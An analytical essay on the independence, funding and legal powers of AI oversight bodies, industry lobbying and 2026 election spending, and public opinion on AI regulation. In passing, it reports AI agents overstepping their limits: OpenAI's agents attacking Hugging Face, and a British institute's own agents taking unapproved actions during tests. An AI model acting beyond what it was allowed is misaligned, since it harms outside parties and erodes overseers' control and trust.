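Most countries have no AI institute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is meant to give every country the same summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer.

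The panel's main product is a yearly report that summarises existing research without telling governments which policies to adopt. The panel has no laboratory and no right to see unreleased models. The report could help a finance ministry in a small country decide which warnings to take seriously, but it will be of little use in judging a new model. At the recent pace, about seven models would top Epoch AI's index between one report and the next.

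The panel also depends on what others publish. If the American centre keeps its results private, the 40 experts will have less to summarise, however good they are.

### Money, people and access compared

None of the bodies below has both a large technical staff and a legal right to test models before release, except possibly China's regulator, whose AI staffing is not public.

| Body | Money | People | Access to models |
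|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| American centre | About $10 million a year | No public figure | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| EU AI Office | No public figure for model oversight alone | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026, with about 40 contract posts planned across two units for 2027 | Can demand access to models on the European market |
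| China's CAC | No public figure for AI | No public figure for AI | Tries out public chatbots before launch |
| New York's DIGIT | Reportedly $10.4 million | A deputy director as its first full-time hire, with help from the rest of the department | No right to test |

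## Independence from industry and from ministers

An overseer can have money, staff and access to models and still not be independent. Developers may influence what it finds or publishes to serve their commercial interests, and ministers may do so to suit the government of the day. Protecting it from one can leave it more exposed to the other.

The law protected America's Atomic Energy Commission from the president, but this protection did not weaken the commission's ties to the nuclear industry, and it left fewer people able to correct them. Britain's fertility authority, by contrast, was better protected from doctors than from ministers.

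Funding New York's AI office, DIGIT, through fees on developers protects it from a governor who wants to cut its budget, but makes its income depend on a handful of companies. If taxpayers funded it instead, it would depend on politicians to approve its budget every year.

Industry and political pressure can also combine. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI until earlier in 2026 and now sits on the president's technology advisory council, the AP reports. Even if a testing body shut out every lobbyist, the government could still instruct it to follow an investor's view of AI.

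### Research on how companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and the researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They counted a policy as captured only if it resulted from industry influence and harmed the public interest.

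Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten named influence through academics. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described.

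Some of the experts' views are now out of date. One thought developers were not seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet sold their products successfully, but they since have. None of the experts suggested that companies were trying to influence the structure of oversight bodies, but within months Anthropic had asked California's legislators to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. Another expert's argument that regulation adds little to the obstacles a newcomer already faces if a single training run costs a billion dollars has held up better.

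Companies might also influence officials by supplying most of the technical information that officials rely on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory with 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers found little sign that public comments alone give industry control of the information.

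However, the study did not measure whose comments changed a rule, and a company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite sources in its comments. Businesses may also leave the formal argument to trade associations, which usually represent industry and cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and reports 249 examples from 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common examples involved influencing public debate, such as by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and trying to evade or stretch existing law.

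Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles also over-represent what reporters find interesting. A self-serving argument may still be correct. For example, GovAI's study of delayed releases gives some support to the complaint that regulation can hold up products.

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying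 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, are catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. In the first half of the year Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined spending reached a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). In the first nine months of the year they spent about $9.4 million, nearly as much as the American testing centre receives in a year.

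The filings show what OpenAI discussed more clearly than what it wanted. Infobae reports that the company discussed both safety oversight frameworks and cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models. It lobbied Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre. It also wanted protection from antitrust law so that competitors could share information. Such protection could help developers warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it could also let them agree on terms that suit them all.

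### The 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the November elections. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main group, Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its contribution was about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

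Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safeguards and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is stronger if general political donations are included, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

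Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, and so did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. The second figure says little about the network's influence because many of its candidates held safe seats. Races in which AI policy was a central issue are more informative:

| Candidate | Outside spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, architect of New York's RAISE Act | $15 million for him from Public First, $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost a Democratic House primary in June |
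| Scott Wiener, author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won a House seat |
| Manny Rutinel, architect of Colorado's AI law | Support from Public First | Won a House seat |

Bores lost although his supporters in the AI fight spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so spending alone did not decide the result. Wiener and Rutinel ran in a very good year for Democrats and might have won anyway. The $3 million figure for Wiener comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, despite support from committees linked to Leading the Future.

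Both networks focused on primaries, where fewer people vote and a candidate may be unknown. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

Campaign spending also does not guarantee that a politician will side with the donors. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. But the network needs fewer allies than its rival does, because a minority of senators can block a bill to regulate AI, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

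This money helps to elect the legislators who will decide a testing body's powers and budget, though none of it goes to the body itself. If a new Congress passes a strong safety law, opponents will point out that Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, helped to elect some of the law's supporters. That would be a fair concern even about a good law, because Anthropic would have an interest in rules that its own practices already satisfy.

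### Gifts and endorsements from developers

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's biosecurity programme, which includes the new AI Biosecurity Lab, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Eastern Eye lists £165 million of public money for the same work: £100 million for the lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. If the companies give the full amount, their contribution will be larger than the government's, based on the value they set for their own products.

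The companies have a legitimate reason to give. The lab will need advanced models, and a developer has good reason to fear that someone will use its product to start a pandemic. The gift may also serve them commercially, because scientists who build their software around one company's model are likely to keep paying for it when the credits run out. Ministers were also considering new duties for developers that autumn, and it is harder to impose strict duties on a donor.

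The terms of the gift would help tell these motives apart. A gift meant mainly for biosecurity would run for a fixed period whatever Parliament did, and would let scientists publish faults in the donors' models. Self-interest would seem more likely if the companies could withdraw the credits at will, or if the offer shrank after Britain passed a law they disliked. The lab could protect itself by keeping some money for competing models.

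METR also accepts computing credits from developers, which is reasonable for a small non-profit that has to run models to test them. But a government can afford to buy at least some of its own access.

OpenAI's political support for oversight raises similar questions. The AP reported that by August the company had asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support, and in September Reuters reported that it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had good reason to want both. After its agents attacked another company in July, a competent government evaluator could reassure customers better than OpenAI itself could. National rules would also bind competitors who might otherwise skimp on safety.

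But the centre has no legal powers, so it is also the mildest overseer OpenAI could support. National rules might replace stricter state ones. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because such a law would cost them little and force competitors to spend more.

OpenAI could make its support more convincing by backing rules that go against its own interests. It could support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place, as Lori Trahan's revised bill would, or ask Congress to let the centre test OpenAI's models without the company's permission and publish the results. Its private advice to legislators would be even better evidence, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less keen on regulation in private than in public. But American lobbying filings list the bills a company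 discussed and need not state its position on them.

While OpenAI asked for national rules, its president, Brockman, was personally one of the largest donors to a network that opposes strict ones. He dropped a planned second donation of $25 million in 2026 after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. Employees whom a developer can't easily replace may restrain its political activity more than a disclosure law does.

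Interest groups other than developers might also influence a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies would put pressure on a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. A medical association might honestly believe that a diagnostic chatbot is unsafe and also know that the chatbot takes patients from its members. The paper uses this as an argument against central regulation, but private auditors have the same problem if a profession can influence the standards they check. The argument better supports keeping any one group from dominating an overseer's board.

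### What the law protects

The table compares how far the law protects five AI bodies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from the politicians above them.

| Body | Its head | Its budget | Its right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | No protection in statute | Ministers decide, though they have promised funding to the end of the decade | None in statute; the institute publishes by custom |
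| American centre | No protection in statute; two directors left within months in 2026 | Congress decides each year | None in statute; officials reportedly stopped its reports on leading models |
| EU AI Office | No separate protection, because the Office is part of the Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | The Commission decides |
| China's CAC | None in the rules on generative AI | The government and Party decide | No duty to publish test results |
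| New York's DIGIT | Reports to the superintendent of financial services | Developers must pay its running costs | Must publish a yearly report from 2028, with incidents combined and anonymised |
| FTC | A statute lists grounds for dismissing commissioners, but Trump dismissed two in 2025 without citing any | Congress decides each year | A statute lets it publish findings, except trade secrets |

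The EU AI Office is better protected than its row in the table suggests, because its duties are set out in law. A hostile commissioner could neglect the work but not abolish it, whereas ministers in Britain or a cabinet secretary in the United States could abolish the equivalent work in their countries.

Of the five AI bodies, only DIGIT is legally required to publish regularly, but that requirement doesn't cover reports on individual models. The American centre has published useful reports of this kind, though no law requires it to publish more.

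A duty to publish would help protect a testing body from both industry and ministers, which few other safeguards do. A statute could require the body to release its findings on each model within, say, 60 days of the launch, withholding only details that would help an attacker. A minister could then not suppress an awkward result, nor could a developer negotiate to keep it secret. Such a duty might make developers less willing to cooperate, so it would work best alongside a legal right to test. A fixed term for the director would also help, but by itself it could protect a director who was too friendly with the industry.

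### Does haste cause capture?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture. This could happen, it argues, because policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who mostly work for dominant technology companies.

This is plausible and fits some of the cases. China's internet regulator softened its generative AI rules within three months, after companies commented. The US Federal Radio Commission rearranged a whole industry before it had its own engineers.

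But companies have also done well when lawmakers took their time, since a delay that lets officials learn also gives opponents time to organise. France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models more than two years after the Commission proposed the Act, and New York's ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped during months of bargaining.

The causes that *Law Proofing the Future* names (rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources) would also affect a legislature that took its time. *Regulatory Markets* lists campaign money, lobbying, shared professional networks and reliance on industry's information as routes to capture, none of which depends on officials acting quickly. Independence probably depends more on what officials do than on how quickly they do it. Britain's taskforce hired its own researchers within months,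 which made the government less dependent on what developers told it, whereas writing detailed rules in the same period would have increased that dependence.

These few cases can't settle the matter because governments in a hurry also tend to give institutions weaker powers, so it is hard to separate the effects of speed from the effects of weak powers.

The British and American testing bodies began without statutes because they were set up quickly, and this left their directors and reports unprotected. Speed is a weaker excuse three years later, since Parliament and Congress have had time to put those protections into law.

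The institute depends on developers for a different reason, which is that British law gives it no right to test their models. Anthropic could therefore withhold Mythos 5.1, and the institute would have had the same problem even after five years of planning. New York took longer to set up its office and still gave it no right to test models. Voluntary access also gives an evaluator a reason to soften a report, since it will need the same company's permission to test the next model.

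Much of the remaining threat to independence comes from ordinary politics. The FTC is more than a century old and can investigate companies without their permission, but Trump still removed two of its commissioners.

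## Public support and what it rests on

The agencies Carpenter studied earned their independence by winning supporters politicians could not ignore. Large majorities in the United States, Britain and the EU want rules for AI, but most Americans doubt that their government will apply them well, and they care more about other issues when they vote.

### Support for rules

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 American adults that ended on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

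Some specific measures are even more popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 American adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported independent review of AI systems before release and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. A 2025 Gallup survey also found majority support for government regulation and for testing by independent experts. Gallup's partner in that survey was a non-profit founded by Eric Schmidt, who had proposed a market in AI testing companies, but other pollsters have found similar results.

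People can easily agree with such proposals when the question mentions no drawbacks. Verasight asked whether companies should have to publish their safety test results, without mentioning that this might delay a product or help an attacker. Campaign groups can push respondents further towards agreement. Before asking about government testing in June, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, told respondents that the tests would look for help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" (AIPI, 2026).

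Polls that make people choose between two aims are better evidence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The result was similar in December 2025, when 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China.

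More Americans favour slowing AI down than oppose it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that same week, most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). A government would struggle to do both, and a politician could claim public support for either.

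Older British and European surveys also suggest public support for AI regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in spring 2024, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. This is weak evidence of support for the AI Office's work on frontier models, because the question was about employers using AI.

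### Trust in the people who would apply them

Americans have much more confidence in the idea of regulating AI than in their government's ability to do it. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

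People can distrust government without opposing regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans were wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints.

Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Five months later, Fox News let voters assign responsibility to more than one group, and more than half gave a great deal of it to both the federal government and the industry (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)). Some of the apparent disagreement in December may therefore have come from making people pick only one group.

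Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC carried out from 24 to 28 September. It found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Donald Trump was handling AI.

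Navigator Research asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI, and independent experts outside government and industry came first. Navigator advises progressive politicians on their messages, so its results deserve some caution. If the finding is right, a testing body has a reason to recruit respected scientists and show that they can disagree with ministers. Moving the American testing centre closer to the White House could make it lose the trust of people who would accept an expert's judgement but not a president's.

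Trust in government also depends on who is in power. In January, 57% of Trump's MAGA supporters were confident in federal regulation of AI, compared with 36% of voters overall. An oversight body that people trust mainly because they like the president could lose their support at the next election.

### Jobs, data centres and votes

Most Americans worry about AI for reasons that a testing body can do little about. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. A testing body that kept models from helping to make bioweapons would still disappoint people whose main worry was unemployment.

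Data centres are a more visible grievance. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. People can see data centre construction and their electricity bills, but not pre-deployment tests. Candidates in both parties have therefore found AI a useful subject without having to discuss frontier models.

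The November 2026 exit polls are hard to interpret because news outlets describe the AI result differently. *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, reports that 56% of a national sample of 79,668 voters called "AI & data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. That was the lowest share among the five issues it listed, behind corruption and the cost of living, at about 90% each, and the Iran war and immigration enforcement, both above 70%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the result as being about data centres, and adds that large majorities opposed having one built in their own community.

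In CBS News (2026) exit polls, voters who had to choose one issue put the economy first and the state of democracy second. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup found similar priorities just before the election, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top. A member of Congress can therefore vote against a testing body's budget when most constituents support it and still have little to fear from them. The donors who spent heavily on the same elections, however, will notice the vote.

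### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

American concern about AI had grown well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier (Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026)). In a February survey of 5,119 adults, majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)).

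The table compares poll results from before and after July 2026. Every row except the last compares results from the same pollster. The figures in the second row come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Opinion | Pollster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | Roughly the same share, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
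| AI needs more regulation | Navigator | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast | Fox News, then AP-NORC | About 60% of voters, January 2026 | 64% of adults, September 2026 |

The first row matters most because the summer's incidents involved loss of control, yet fear of it hardly changed. The largest change concerned weapons, and the Iran war may explain it better than an attack on a company that hosts AI models. The small difference in the last row may come from the wording, since Fox News asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked about its development.

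Reuters/Ipsos also found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September sample had 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could be due to chance. The August poll is also a poor baseline because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the first incidents in July.

Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the incidents. By late September, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned with a warning about human extinction, 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and an election campaign was under way. Researchers can separate such causes better if they survey the same people before and after an event, as Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers did in Switzerland around the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.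 Acceptance of nuclear power fell only moderately, and people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones.

The incidents may have influenced politicians more than the public. Support for independent review was already at 89% in June, so it had little room to grow. But Andy Burnham's government gave AI far more attention in the autumn than in July.

### Whether a crisis is a good time to build

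The best argument for building governance institutions late is that legislators often ignore a popular proposal until something goes wrong. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years investigating the American drug industry, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. That October, Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill that required companies to prove a drug worked before selling it.

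Thalidomide's problem was safety, but the main innovation of the 1962 US drug law that followed was to require proof that drugs worked. Legislators had drafted the bill before the disaster and passed it afterwards. The FDA also had staff who could apply it, including Frances Kelsey, who had refused to approve thalidomide. A government that wants to use a crisis well should therefore have a draft law and experts ready. Britain had the experts in 2026 but no AI bill, so ministers made do with a late clause in a cybersecurity bill.

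Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that people are alarmed to discover a problem, expect a quick solution, and lose interest once they learn what the solution would cost. He added that institutions created while interest is high usually outlast it.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 followed much of that course. Before the spill, 63% of Americans favoured more offshore drilling, according to Pew. Support fell to 44% in June 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico, and recovered to 57% by the following March. The government had ordered a six-month pause in deepwater drilling, but a judge blocked the first order within weeks because officials had not justified stopping every rig.

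The government also broke up the agency responsible, which had collected revenue from oil companies while policing their safety. The separate safety bureau opened in October 2011, after public opinion had largely recovered. It did not issue its main new rule on controlling wells until 2016, and the first Trump administration relaxed that rule in 2019. The crisis gave the government enough public support to reorganise the agency, but little of it remained when officials finished the technical rules.

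Legal scholars disagree about how legislators should use such a short opportunity. Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had rushed through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron, and that research gave little support to some of its provisions, including the ban on auditors selling consulting to their clients. She later proposed that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless legislators renew them. John Coffee replied that ordinary investors are too scattered to defeat an organised industry except just after a crash. He thought an expiry date would give the industry a second chance to defeat the law once the public had stopped paying attention.

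For AI, the disagreement depends partly on which powers are meant. Romano's case for review is strong for technical thresholds, which will age quickly. A duty to let evaluators test models, or to publish what they find, doesn't depend much on any particular generation of models. An expiry date on those duties would mostly help opponents. It would also make recruitment harder for bodies like New York's AI office, which already has to hire while Congress considers overriding the state's law.

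### How an overseer earns trust

For a 1993 article, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how 45 hypothetical news events would affect their trust in a local nuclear plant's managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it, though the size of the effect in real life is uncertain because the events were hypothetical. A safety body has the added difficulty that its successes are usually events that did not happen.

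Reassuring people about a risk, though tempting, can damage their trust if the risk proves real. In 1990 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of cameras to show that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease" (BSE). Six years later the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human illness, and people felt betrayed. A public inquiry found that officials had not lied about the risk, which they believed to be remote, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

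Britain's agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. Parliament gave much of the safety work to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 with a statutory power to publish its advice to ministers. Its board makes most decisions in public meetings. Consumers can see what the experts recommended even when ministers decide otherwise. No British or American AI testing body has the same legal power to publish its advice.

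Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on its own agents' unapproved actions during tests. This probably embarrassed it in the short term, but it gave outsiders some reason to believe the institute when it reports on a developer's mistakes. The American centre took a longer-term risk when it stopped publishing reports on leading models. If one of those models later causes serious harm, people will ask what officials knew and will have no earlier report to consult.

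Consultation can also backfire if participants think it is only for show. Campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops on the EU's Code of Practice. An overseer can reduce this suspicion by publishing who met whom and explaining why it accepted or rejected each proposal.

### A citizens' assembly in Taiwan

Taiwan's digital ministry tried a more demanding kind of consultation in March 2024, when fake celebrity endorsements, many of them made with AI, were luring people into investment scams. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then selected about 450 volunteers who as a group resembled the population in age, sex and region. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, questioned experts and debated proposals, then gave their opinions in a survey.

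Most participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement. The ministry used the results to draft rules, and in July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law. The law requires large platforms to verify advertisers and disclose when an advertisement uses an AI-generated likeness of a person. The assembly's effect is hard to measure, because scams had already made the public angry and the ministry had chosen the subject. Still, the participants had heard objections before they answered, which makes their support more informative than agreement with a single poll question.

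Scam advertisements suit this method because most people have seen one. Most citizens could not usefully debate how to test a model for cyberattack skills, but they could discuss how much risk to accept in exchange for earlier access to a useful model. In Britain, the Commons committee that proposed a new regulator would leave that question to ministers. A minister who had first put it to a citizens' assembly could better defend the answer when a developer or another government objected to a delayed launch.
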